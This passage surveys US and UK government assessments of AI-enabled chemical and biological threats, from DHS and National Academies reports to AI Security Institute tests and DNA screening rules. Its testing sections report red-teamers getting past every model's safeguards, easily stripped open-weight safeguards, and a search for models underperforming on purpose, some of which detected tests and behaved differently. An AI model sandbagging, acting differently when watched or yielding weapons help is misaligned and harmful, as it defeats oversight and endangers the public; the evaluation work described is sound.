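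That calmer view rested on two grounds. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reports that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, invented false answers or relied on doubtful data, although the department expected accuracy to improve. Attackers would also still need a laboratory, but Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) notes the department's concern that commercial laboratories operated over the internet could weaken that barrier. The first ground is out of date because it concerned the models of early 2024. Several generations of more capable models have followed, so the "not yet" is not a reliable description of AI today. The need for a laboratory depends less on model quality.

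According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the report also found that the United States had no overarching legal framework for AI research and development, and that dividing the work among many agencies made it harder to share information. The department warned that known weaknesses in chemical and biological security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, intended or not. Citing an example from chemistry, Callahan told GZERO Media that she would have liked to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a security programme for chemical plants, back in force.

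Many of the recommendations concerned data and models. The department wanted criteria for keeping sensitive information, such as genetic sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of public databases that AI developers could use for training. It proposed standard questions for testing language models, with a threshold for unacceptably dangerous answers. It also proposed outside testing before release and reports of hazards afterwards. Providers of high-risk tools would check who their customers were. A "safe harbour" would protect people who reported a problem, including one they had caused by accident.

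Biden had asked how to regulate or oversee the models, and the department mostly proposed voluntary measures. Callahan said her office was not initially seeking new legal powers but might do so if gaps appeared. She wanted the government to give private developers guidelines and benchmarks for their own tests rather than test their models itself. She drew on the example of online advertising in the early 2000s, when companies signed broad privacy pledges and each interpreted them differently. She argued that common standards would prevent a similar race to the bottom in AI, but such standards would not supply the real means of enforcement that she said the advertising pledges had lacked.

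None of the findings was binding. The department told reporters that it would include AI in its established threat and risk assessments and use the results in planning and purchasing. Its planners had made little use of earlier assessments, so this promise would have needed checking.

### The National Academies study

The second assessment is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). A committee of experts reviewed published research and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. The Defense Department, the Army Research Office and the National Academy of Sciences paid for the work.

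The committee studied biological AI tools, including language models trained or fine-tuned on biological data. It considered general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude only as possible future assistants for operating those tools. The members saw no classified information. The National Academies state that the report "is not intended to be a threat assessment", so it does not estimate who might want to attack or how likely an attack is. Neither of the two assessments that Biden ordered included an experiment on whether a chatbot helps a novice in the laboratory.

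The committee assessed the uplift from these tools, which it called ∆AI. For a full risk assessment, it referred readers to a framework the Academies published in 2018. The framework's four factors are the same four that Walsh recommended for ranking the dangers of AI.

The committee found that AI helps most when scientists are forming ideas and designing experiments, and can also help them learn from results. It does not replace building and testing. The committee then considered three harmful uses, from the simplest to the most complex.

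| Possible misuse | What the committee concluded about the tools it reviewed |
|---|---|
| Designing a single biological molecule, such as a toxin | Possible already, but the harm would probably stay local |
| Modifying a known pathogen to make it more harmful | Tools might model very specific features, but lacked enough data and could not represent the full biology |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | No available tool could do it, and no suitable training data were known to exist |

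The ranking is reassuring in that the feasible designs were the least able to cause an epidemic, since a toxin does not reproduce. It also makes the assessment depend heavily on the third row, the development the committee thought would raise the risk most.

A laboratory result from later in 2025 is relevant to that row. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They used a well-studied phage as their template, and only a minority of the designs they built were viable. The experiment produced nothing dangerous to people, and it confirmed that testing is still necessary. But it means the committee's unqualified statement about viral design is now too strong, at least for very small viruses of this kind.

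Progress elsewhere seems to have been more gradual. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research group that also works on biological risks, described "steady, incremental progress" in the spring 2026 edition of its review of AI and biology. Protein design had improved, and AI systems that write and run code had made computational biology easier to enter. Easier entry affects who can use design tools, which may matter as much as how good the tools are.

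The committee expected its findings to become outdated and recommended an "if-then" strategy. Officials would decide in advance which assessment a particular dataset or capability should trigger, watch for it to appear, and then carry out the assessment. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, the government would test whether AI models could use those links to predict or design severity. The strategy starts with data because a model can't learn a relationship that its training data don't contain. It avoids guessing when a capability will arrive but requires monitoring, which the committee assigned to the Defense Department and the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, which tests models.

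The two assessments make different recommendations about data. The Academies called for the government to create more high-quality biological datasets for AI and make them public, since a shortage of data also slows work on vaccines and drugs. Homeland Security wanted to keep some of the most sensitive data from being used for AI. The recommendations are compatible if the protected category is small and well defined, but it is hard to define because the same facts about how a virus causes disease can help someone design a treatment or make the virus more dangerous. The committee suggested weighing risks against benefits but did not say where the line should be.

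### What ended in January 2025

Trump's revocation ended the order's standing duties. These included testing and reporting requirements for AI developers, according to *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters. The training compute thresholds ended with the reporting duty, so companies were no longer generally required to tell officials about large biological models.

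The two written assessments survived because each was a single task. Homeland Security had already finished its report, and the Defense Department had already commissioned the National Academies' study. The Academies published the study in March 2025, when *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced it. However, the order no longer created any pressure to act on either assessment. The Academies' "if-then" strategy needs continuous monitoring, which the study could only recommend.

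The order also called for a national security memorandum, which was issued in October 2024 and went further than the Homeland Security report. According to the National Academies, it directed the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. It also called for a plan for classified evaluations of how models could contribute to chemical and biological threats. The memorandum was a separate document, so revoking the order did not in itself cancel it.

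Biden's order led to a screening framework for synthetic DNA, and agencies that fund life science research were to require, as a condition of their grants, that suppliers comply with it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that the Trump administration dropped the framework in 2025 and promised a stronger one. On 2 October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), written for lawyers, reported that a federal standard would change on 13 October and that the guidance companies needed had not appeared. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and DNA suppliers would have had good reason to be unsure which rules applied.

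### Rules for laboratory research

Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed in May 2025, covers the safety of biological research. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace two of the previous administration's policies, one on dangerous experiments and one on DNA screening. The order includes controls on research but does not require anyone to assess AI.

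The policy that replaced the first one is dated 20 July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that it bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, with serious consequences for society. The older rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Institutions with federal life science funding must now check all proposed and current projects against the specified outcomes, whatever the organism. Doubtful cases may still be funded after an independent body reviews them. An institution that violates the policy can lose its grants and become ineligible for funding for up to five years.

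These assessments cover individual projects. They bear on AI mainly when a scientist plans to make a computer-designed agent, so they do not provide an overall assessment of what AI tools can do. They also do not cover work by attackers, who do not submit research proposals.

### Access to AI models

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, came closest to restoring an assessment of AI. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluate frontier models for national security risks with agencies that have expertise in cyber and CBRN threats. For biosecurity, it called for mandatory DNA screening by suppliers to federally funded institutions, a way for those suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and regularly updated evaluations of AI. But the plan was a statement of policy, and it gave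 the centre no legal right to examine a model and no date for a public report.

An order of 2 June 2026 then created a formal route for government access to AI models, though for a different purpose. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to require a licence or any other approval.

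The length of the window was a compromise. An early draft had allowed up to 90 days, and companies had pushed for 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). The article traces the order to alarm about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals.

This order requires an assessment of AI only for its use in hacking and does not mention chemical or biological weapons. A tool that designs proteins but has no hacking ability could not become a covered model, even if its biological capabilities were worrying. Officials who receive a general-purpose model for its cyber skills might be able to test its biological knowledge as well, if the developer agrees, but the order does not require them to. The pending American AI Security Act would require such testing.

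### The DNA screening policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, the promised successor to the Biden framework. It covers synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that laboratories can use to make their own. The new policy requires certification, whereas Biden's order had suggested that suppliers could simply attest that they followed the rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must write the standards and tests for certification.

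The change will take effect in stages over 340 days, until October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting in *Science*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also approved, but he warned of the workload for biosafety staff and pointed out that the requirement applies only to federally funded researchers. He hoped that suppliers would choose to screen all their customers.

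Under this policy, NIST will test whether suppliers' screening works, but the policy does not require anyone to assess how much AI adds to the danger. Officials may not need a precise estimate to justify screening, because it makes sense whether AI has increased the risk a little or a lot, and it would have made sense without AI. The size of the risk matters more when the government decides how much to spend on screening compared with vaccines or hospital preparedness, which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks deserve more resources.

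Screening also has unusually broad political support, which helps explain why it returned under Trump when the reporting duty for AI developers did not. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes screening's momentum to bipartisan agreement on national security, past incidents and an industry that wants screening requirements written into law. The heads of leading AI companies signed an open letter supporting screening in June 2026. As ChinaTalk observes, the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and only lightly on AI developers.

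The policy can't cover every supplier or customer. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins expects that foreign companies may adopt American standards anyway to keep access to the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress would have to pass a law to cover privately funded domestic buyers, and that the text for such a law already exists.

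## Written threat assessments by other governments

British officials have written several assessments of AI-enabled chemical and biological threats since 2023. They draw on published research, advice from specialists and, in some cases, intelligence, but do not run experiments for these assessments.

### Two papers for the Bletchley summit

The UK government published two papers on AI risks before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The shorter one, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, covered roughly the next 18 months and drew partly on intelligence assessments. It left out military risks, so it provides little information on how AI might aid a state's weapons programme.

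The paper covers chemical and biological weapons under the heading "weapon instruction". Officials wrote that violent people outside government could use generative AI to assemble knowledge for attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. The safeguards AI companies were building varied in effectiveness. An attacker would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily write down. Those barriers had been falling, and AI could make them fall faster.

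British officials use a "probability yardstick" that gives certain phrases a numerical meaning. Applying it to the paper shows where the government was confident.

| Judgement for the period to 2025 | Official phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI will let less sophisticated attackers do things that were previously beyond them | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Dependence on physical supply chains will still hinder the use of AI for sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
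| Governments will lack full insight into private companies' progress | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| AI will speed up some neighbouring technologies, a group that includes biotechnology | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| AI can help people assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons | None | None |
| AI could speed up the fall in the other barriers to making weapons | None | None |

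The first judgement covers every kind of attack, including hacking and fraud, so it does not establish that AI helps anyone to make a weapon. The two statements that deal directly with weapons include no probability. Officials were most definite about the supply chain, but they did not estimate how much it hinders an attacker. The word "impediment" could describe a barrier that stops anywhere from one attempt in ten to 99 in 100.

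The period the paper covered has ended, but its argument about supply chains is still fairly sound, as is the Homeland Security report's similar point about laboratories.

The longer paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, was a discussion document for the summit. Eight outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, commented on a draft. The UK government stated that the paper did not represent its policy. Officials acknowledged that some experts thought the risks were overstated, and said they had concentrated on the evidence for risk. The paper is therefore a case for further research rather than a balanced survey.

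The paper's passage on chemistry and biology is cautious. It says that frontier models could give instructions tailored to the user and had some ability to plan laboratory experiments and find faults in them. A model connected to a robotic laboratory could direct the experiments itself. The paper mainly covered general-purpose AI, but it noted that a chatbot can also operate a specialised design tool for someone who would struggle to use it alone. Developers often release the code of such tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply.

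Officials judged that the effect of existing systems on chemical and biological security was "still limited" and noted that experts disagreed about the size of the future risk. They identified the main gap in the evidence as the lack of studies comparing frontier models with existing tools such as web search, without which nobody could tell whether the models gave people more help.

Participants at the summit reached a firmer conclusion in a discussion of misuse on 1 November, chaired by François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), the latest systems, such as GPT-4, made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons. Britain published this record of the discussion as chair of the summit, not as a statement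 of its own policy. The discussion paper had just noted that a comparison with web search was missing, and a conversation between ministers and experts could not provide one. The governments at the summit also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a broader statement about AI risk.

### The biological security strategy

Britain had already published a plan for all biological threats, from crop pests to deliberate attacks. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, points out that the 2018 edition did not mention AI. The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), published that June, does mention it, largely as a scientific opportunity. Officials praise AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, and note that the company consulted more than 30 experts before releasing it.

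In the strategy's section on responsible innovation, officials warned that combining biology with robotics and AI had made automated laboratory work possible and so created a "cyberbiosecurity" risk, meaning weaknesses in the computer systems and data on which modern biology depends. This danger is different from the one described in the summit papers. Officials also warned in the same section that someone could deliberately build a new pathogen, but that warning was about DNA synthesis.

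The strategy also repeats a forecast from the government's wider review of security and foreign policy that a terrorist group is "likely" to launch a successful CBRN attack by 2030. On the probability yardstick, "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent. The forecast covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and sets no minimum number of casualties, so a small attack with an industrial chemical would count. It therefore can't be used as a baseline for how much AI adds to the risk of an engineered pandemic.

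No act of Parliament seems to have required the strategy. Ministers presented it "by Command of His Majesty", the usual form for papers that a government lays before Parliament on its own initiative. Yet unlike the American bill of 2023, it links findings to responses. The government promised to forecast every year how long-term trends would affect its biological security policies, and to publish a redacted forecast where possible. If a threat grew, decision-makers would review it and recommend action to ministers.

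One part of this system, a data service called the Biothreats Radar, now works. It combines government data with openly available information, and 14 departments and agencies use it. Officials relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. Because the Radar tracks diseases in people, animals and plants, it is better suited to detecting the effects of an attack than to detecting a worrying new capability in an AI model.

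By 2026 the UK government had become more direct about AI. Its annual progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), said that advances in AI, DNA synthesis and laboratory robotics were giving more people the skills and knowledge to do high-risk research cheaply, which raised the risk of accidental misuse and gave hostile actors "new opportunities" to pursue biological weapons. It also warned that someone could corrupt the data used to train biological models or tamper with automated laboratories. The report gave no probabilities for these dangers, and because it discussed several technologies together, readers cannot tell how much of the added risk it attributed to AI.

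In the same report, the government committed to examine options for a law that would include measures against the misuse of AI-enabled biological capabilities, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". It also committed to decide whether to make its voluntary guidance on DNA screening a legal requirement. Keir Starmer's government made these commitments in July 2026. That government has since ended, and its successor need not keep them.

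### AI in the national risk registers

Britain also compares biological and chemical attacks with floods, power cuts and other emergencies. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials place chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks among the most significant risks.

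The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials assess risks. For each risk, they describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Panels of outside experts then challenge the assessments. Officials score each scenario's impact and likelihood from one to five. They judge malicious acts over the next two years and other risks over the next five, because malicious threats can change faster.

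The likelihood scores correspond to these ranges:

- 1: below 0.2 per cent
- 2: 0.2 to 1 per cent
- 3: 1 to 5 per cent
- 4: 5 to 25 per cent
- 5: above 25 per cent

The upper limit of each middle band is five times the lower one. Such wide bands suit comparisons between very different emergencies, but they make the scores insensitive to moderate changes. If AI doubled the chance of an attack from 1.5 to 3 per cent, the score would stay at three. A second doubling, to 6 per cent, would raise it to four. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that AI has made no difference, and a higher score does not show how large the change was or what caused it.

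The worst-case scenario has a similar limitation. If AI made small attacks more common but did not change the likelihood of the chosen scenario, the score might not change.

The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that can make sudden emergencies more likely or more serious, and does not score it on this scale. Officials responsible for each entry in the register must show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with it. Those who assess a CBRN attack therefore have a reason to consider AI every time they revise the entry. The guide's example of AI's influence is hacking, where AI makes attacks faster and lowers the skill they require.

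The UK government examines these long-term problems in a companion document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, and the government calls it its first purpose-built assessment of medium- and long-term risks. Officials decided that ordinary estimates of probability and impact worked poorly for slow, connected changes, so they reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how one risk might affect another. They say the analysis is not a prediction.

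AI has its own chapter under technology, and the expansion of engineering biology has one under biosecurity. AI-enabled weapons involve both risks, so assessing them depends more on the mapping exercise than on either chapter. Officials encourage organisations to combine risks from the document into scenarios. This helps with planning but does not produce an estimate that anyone could later compare with events.

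Neither document has a fixed update schedule. The government updates the register "at appropriate intervals", and ministers said in 2025 that they planned a new chronic risks analysis before the end of the current Parliament. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in Parliament whether the national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He answered that the science department keeps a separate register of AI risks (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

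### Chemical weapons and the Swiss experiment

Most of these British papers cover biology better than chemistry. The UK government's *Eroding norms and emerging threats* (2025) is a partial exception. It begins with chemical attacks that did not need AI. International investigators held the Assad government in Syria responsible for at least nine attacks with nerve agents or toxic industrial chemicals, and Russia used a nerve agent in Britain in 2018. These cases suggest that fear of the consequences restrains some states more than a lack of technical knowledge does. An assessment that looked only at what AI adds to an attacker's knowledge would miss the role of this fear.

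Officials warned that machine learning could create unanticipated dangers, which would weaken any defence based on a fixed list of threat materials. Customs officers and suppliers can easily check a name against a list, but the list may not include a new molecule with effects similar to those of a listed one.

An experiment prompted by a Swiss government conference had already made this worry concrete. Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, runs a series of meetings on how scientific advances could affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to speak about how its AI could be misused. The company's researchers had given misuse little thought, so they tried it in a computer experiment.

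Drug developers normally use such a model to find molecules that might treat a disease and to avoid toxic ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes the exercise, in which the researchers made toxicity the goal. In less than six hours the model generated about 40,000 molecules that met their scoring threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents and others were new. Senator Budd's office later cited the study in support of the American bill.

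The team made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would have been as poisonous as the model predicted. A chemical weapon must also be possible to make in quantity, stable enough to store and practical to release. The team acknowledged that it had not made the molecules or studied how to make them, but argued that making them might be easier than it seemed because oversight of companies that make chemicals to order was weak.

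Their reply is persuasive as a criticism of controls but less so as evidence of a greater danger. An attacker who wants to kill people can already read about agents that work, while a list of 40,000 untested candidates would require a great deal of chemical work before it was any advantage. A new molecule would be most attractive to someone who needed to evade a control list or a detector, and that person would probably have the resources of a state. The experiment did show that a small company could quickly turn a useful model to a harmful purpose, which is a good reason for assessors to include specialised chemical tools as well as chatbots.

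### An index of biological tools

The Swiss exercise concerned one model, whereas the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025) covered 57 biological AI tools. RAND Europe, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed the tools for their potential for misuse and placed 13 in the highest category. Eight of those 13 were fully open source.

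The 13 tools make up 23 per cent of the group, but that share does not apply to biological AI in general, because the researchers selected leading tools. The finding about openness has clearer consequences for policy. Although a government can ask a company to restrict access to a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, it has no comparable way to recall a tool that people have already downloaded. If the ratings are sound, officials who want to limit access will have more success with tools that developers have not yet released.

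An index of this kind can help identify which tools deserve closer study. Its ratings depend on judgement about what a tool might contribute, because testing this directly would be too dangerous. An attacker may get little practical use from a tool in the highest category but overcome a particular obstacle with a lower-rated one.

### Shared judgements and secret evidence

Governments also share their assessments. Britain has presented papers on AI risks to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials and equipment that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. It also proposed a G7 working group on biological weapons. Sharing papers helps countries adopt compatible controls, but it makes their agreement harder to interpret, because governments that reach the same view after reading the same British paper have not reached it independently.

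Governments can be more confident in their assessments when they have physical evidence. Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands concluded that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin that analysts identified in biological samples from him. Governments have no comparable sample to analyse when they assess whether AI has made a future attack more likely.

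Intelligence can help answer that question, since an agency may know that a group has tried to recruit a chemist or has asked a chatbot about pathogens, but the public usually has to take such information on trust. The first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review published in 2025, called chemical and biological risk difficult to assess because "much of the relevant research is classified", as quoted in Professional Security's *AI safety report*. The British government also leaves some highly sensitive risks out of its public register and keeps the full assessment secret.

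Written assessments are more useful when readers can evaluate their argument without seeing secret material. Anyone can examine the claim that an attacker still needs supplies and practical skill, and use it to look for gaps in how suppliers check their customers. Estimating how much AI has raised the risk requires measurements, which officials did not have in 2023. British policymakers now plan to draw on tests of AI models, including those in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares AI systems with PhD-level experts on chemistry and biology tasks.

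## Tests of AI models by government institutes

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to give officials a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Over the next two years, its staff tested more than 30 frontier systems. The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 combines their results and covers large language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most of the chemistry and biology tests involve no human user, though the institute also studies people who use the models in a laboratory. Researchers usually give a model each task ten times, because its answers vary, and compare its average score with the score of human specialists, called the expert baseline.

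### Open-ended questions

The institute's simplest test is an exam with two private sets of questions, one for chemistry and one for biology. Each set has more than 280 questions on experimental design, the output of scientific software, laboratory technique and general knowledge. Models write their answers rather than choose from a list. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry.

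In 2022 models scored about 40 per cent below the biologists. Models overtook the biologists at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60 per cent higher. These percentages are relative to the biologists' score of 38 per cent, so the models scored about 23 per cent in 2022, and the best reached about 61 per cent in 2025, which is 23 percentage points above the biologists.

A biologist who knows one field thoroughly may do badly on questions about another, so experts who averaged 38 per cent may still know their own fields well. The institute also accepted four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent to a doctorate, and people with that background may know less about laboratory technique than working scientists do. A model that beats this group's average has shown broad knowledge, but a specialist in a particular problem might still know more about it.

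CSET gave a more general warning in 2024, when it answered a request from NIST for advice on testing chemical and biological AI models. It argued that people can easily read too much into a model's ability to produce a particular output or perform a set task.

### Written protocols

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Writing one requires planning as well as knowledge, because a missing step can ruin the experiment. The institute asks models to write protocols for biological procedures that have both beneficial and harmful uses. An automated judge made of AI models then scores each protocol from one to ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work. To check the scale, the institute arranged laboratory tests of selected protocols.

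Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. They can write one in seconds, whereas a human expert needs several hours, and they can adapt the text to the reader's level of knowledge.

This scale is more useful to a risk assessor than the exam because a score of five has a practical meaning. Its reliability is harder to judge because the laboratory check covered only some of the protocols, and the value of that check depends on how many the scientists tried and how many failed. The grader is also the same kind of AI system as the models it grades, and the institute is still working on ways to check its automatic graders. Even a sound protocol leaves out much of the tacit knowledge that an experiment requires.

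### Laboratory troubleshooting

Experiments often fail for reasons that the protocol does not mention. In some of its exam questions, the institute therefore describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks what to do. Experts scored 44 per cent on these questions in biology and 38 per cent in chemistry. A model first outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested had done so. The best scored almost 90 per cent above the experts' biology score, or just under 84 per cent.

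A beginner may not know how to describe a problem in words, so the institute also tests advice based on images. A question might show bacterial colonies in a dish or an instrument reading, with text that imitates a novice asking for help. Experts scored 42, 48 and 64 per cent on three tasks of this kind. Models gave much worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory until mid-2025, when some first outperformed the experts.

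SecureBio, an American non-profit, has a similar test, the Virology Capabilities Test, with 322 troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22 per cent, while the latest models in early 2026 scored 55 to 61 per cent. The table shows the best of those scores beside the British results.

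| Test | Expert score | Best model score | Lead in percentage points | Lead relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British biology exam | 38% | about 61% | 23 | 60% |
| British biology troubleshooting | 44% | just under 84% | almost 40 | almost 90% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 61% | 39 | 177% |

The best models earned about the same share of the marks on the British biology exam and the virology test. Their relative lead over human experts was nearly three times as large on the virology test because the experts found it much harder. A claim such as "60 per cent better than experts" therefore depends on how hard the questions are for experts as well as on how good the model is.

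The models' lead over experts also depends on which experts take the test. The newspaper reports that the models score about as well in virology as teams of top virologists, so they have no lead over a team. A team is the better comparison for a state weapons programme, which can hire one. For a small group with no virologist, even a model that only matched a single expert's score would be a large improvement.

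### Agents with search and software tools

An agent is an AI model that can use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The institute's published example in biology is the design of plasmids, small circles of DNA that genetic engineers use routinely. The agent must find the right DNA sequences in online databases, assemble them in order and save the result as a text file. In the easier version, researchers give it the database reference for each sequence. In the harder version, they describe only the goal, and the agent must work out which sequences it needs and where to find them.

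By 2025, models could retrieve sequences even in the harder version, but they still struggled to complete a design from beginning to end and sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order. The institute nevertheless expects that AI might shorten plasmid design from weeks to days. Both findings make sense if a trained biologist is in charge, who can correct the order and still save most of the time. A novice might not notice the mistake, so agents at this stage probably offered more to people with some skill than to complete beginners.

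SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a newer test with a similar pattern of results. The test compared AI agents with biologists who had doctorates and coding experience. The agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that required biological creativity.

### Tests of safeguards

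Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, including ones the models are able to fulfil, and some add monitoring that blocks harmful answers. The institute's staff pose as attackers to test these defences, and by the end of 2025 they had found a way past them in every system they had tested. The effort required varied greatly. An expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model and more than seven hours for another, released six months later. The institute cautions that whether a model answers is not a measure of danger, since the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

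Safeguards offer much less protection once anyone can download a model. Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up the US government's capacity to test AI models at NIST (RAND, *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, 2026), later led a study of open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she explains that her team found these models about as capable as frontier models and their safeguards cheap and easy to remove. A realistic test of an open-weight model is therefore one run without safeguards.

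### How much the scores can show

The scores may be too low because the institute's staff often cannot fine-tune a company's model (train it further on data of their choice), although a determined attacker might be able to fine-tune an open-weight model. The staff also do not always build the best possible tools around a model or give it as much computing power as it could use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable agents appear.

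A model might also do badly on purpose. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of this and found none, although a few models detected that they were in a test and behaved differently.

A high score may also overstate the danger, because the tests cover only part of the path to an attack. The British tests mainly cover three of Walsh's six steps: planning, obtaining biological data and making the agent. Guerra says the whole path is very hard to test, so assessors rely on tests of single stages.

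The published scores also cover only models released by October 2025, and developers have since released several more capable generations. Most of the institute's public evaluations of individual models in 2026 concern hacking. Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a question that every model answers correctly cannot distinguish between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks had become uninformative in this way. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks.

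Most of the British results concern general-purpose models, but in October 2026 the institute published work on specialised biological tools. It found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard but might not withstand later fine-tuning. By contrast, a 2025 study of language models by the University of Oxford, the institute and the research group EleutherAI had found that the effect of filtering survived further training. The institute also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, any policy that relies on restricting access to the original tools would be weaker.

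### Joint tests with the United States

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together and to share research, staff and access to models. They published two joint pre-release evaluations that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Both models are now obsolete, so the tests matter mainly as evidence that two governments could examine the same commercial product before its release.

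The cooperation continued under the Trump administration, but the published results shifted towards hacking. In July 2026 the two bodies issued a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The assessment covered only the model's cyber capabilities.

### The American centre's work on chemistry and biology

By October 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of NIST. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

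CAISI has tested many models but published little about chemistry or biology. In May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of advanced models that companies had not released. That total covers every subject, so readers cannot tell from it how many evaluations dealt with weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

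The clearest public result is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre and published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose the subject. DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions, whereas most earlier tests used openly harmful requests. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected them, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

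Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They generally answered about 50 per cent correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. These scores cannot be compared directly with the British chemistry scores, because the questions differ and a model's score is hard to interpret without an expert score on the same questions.

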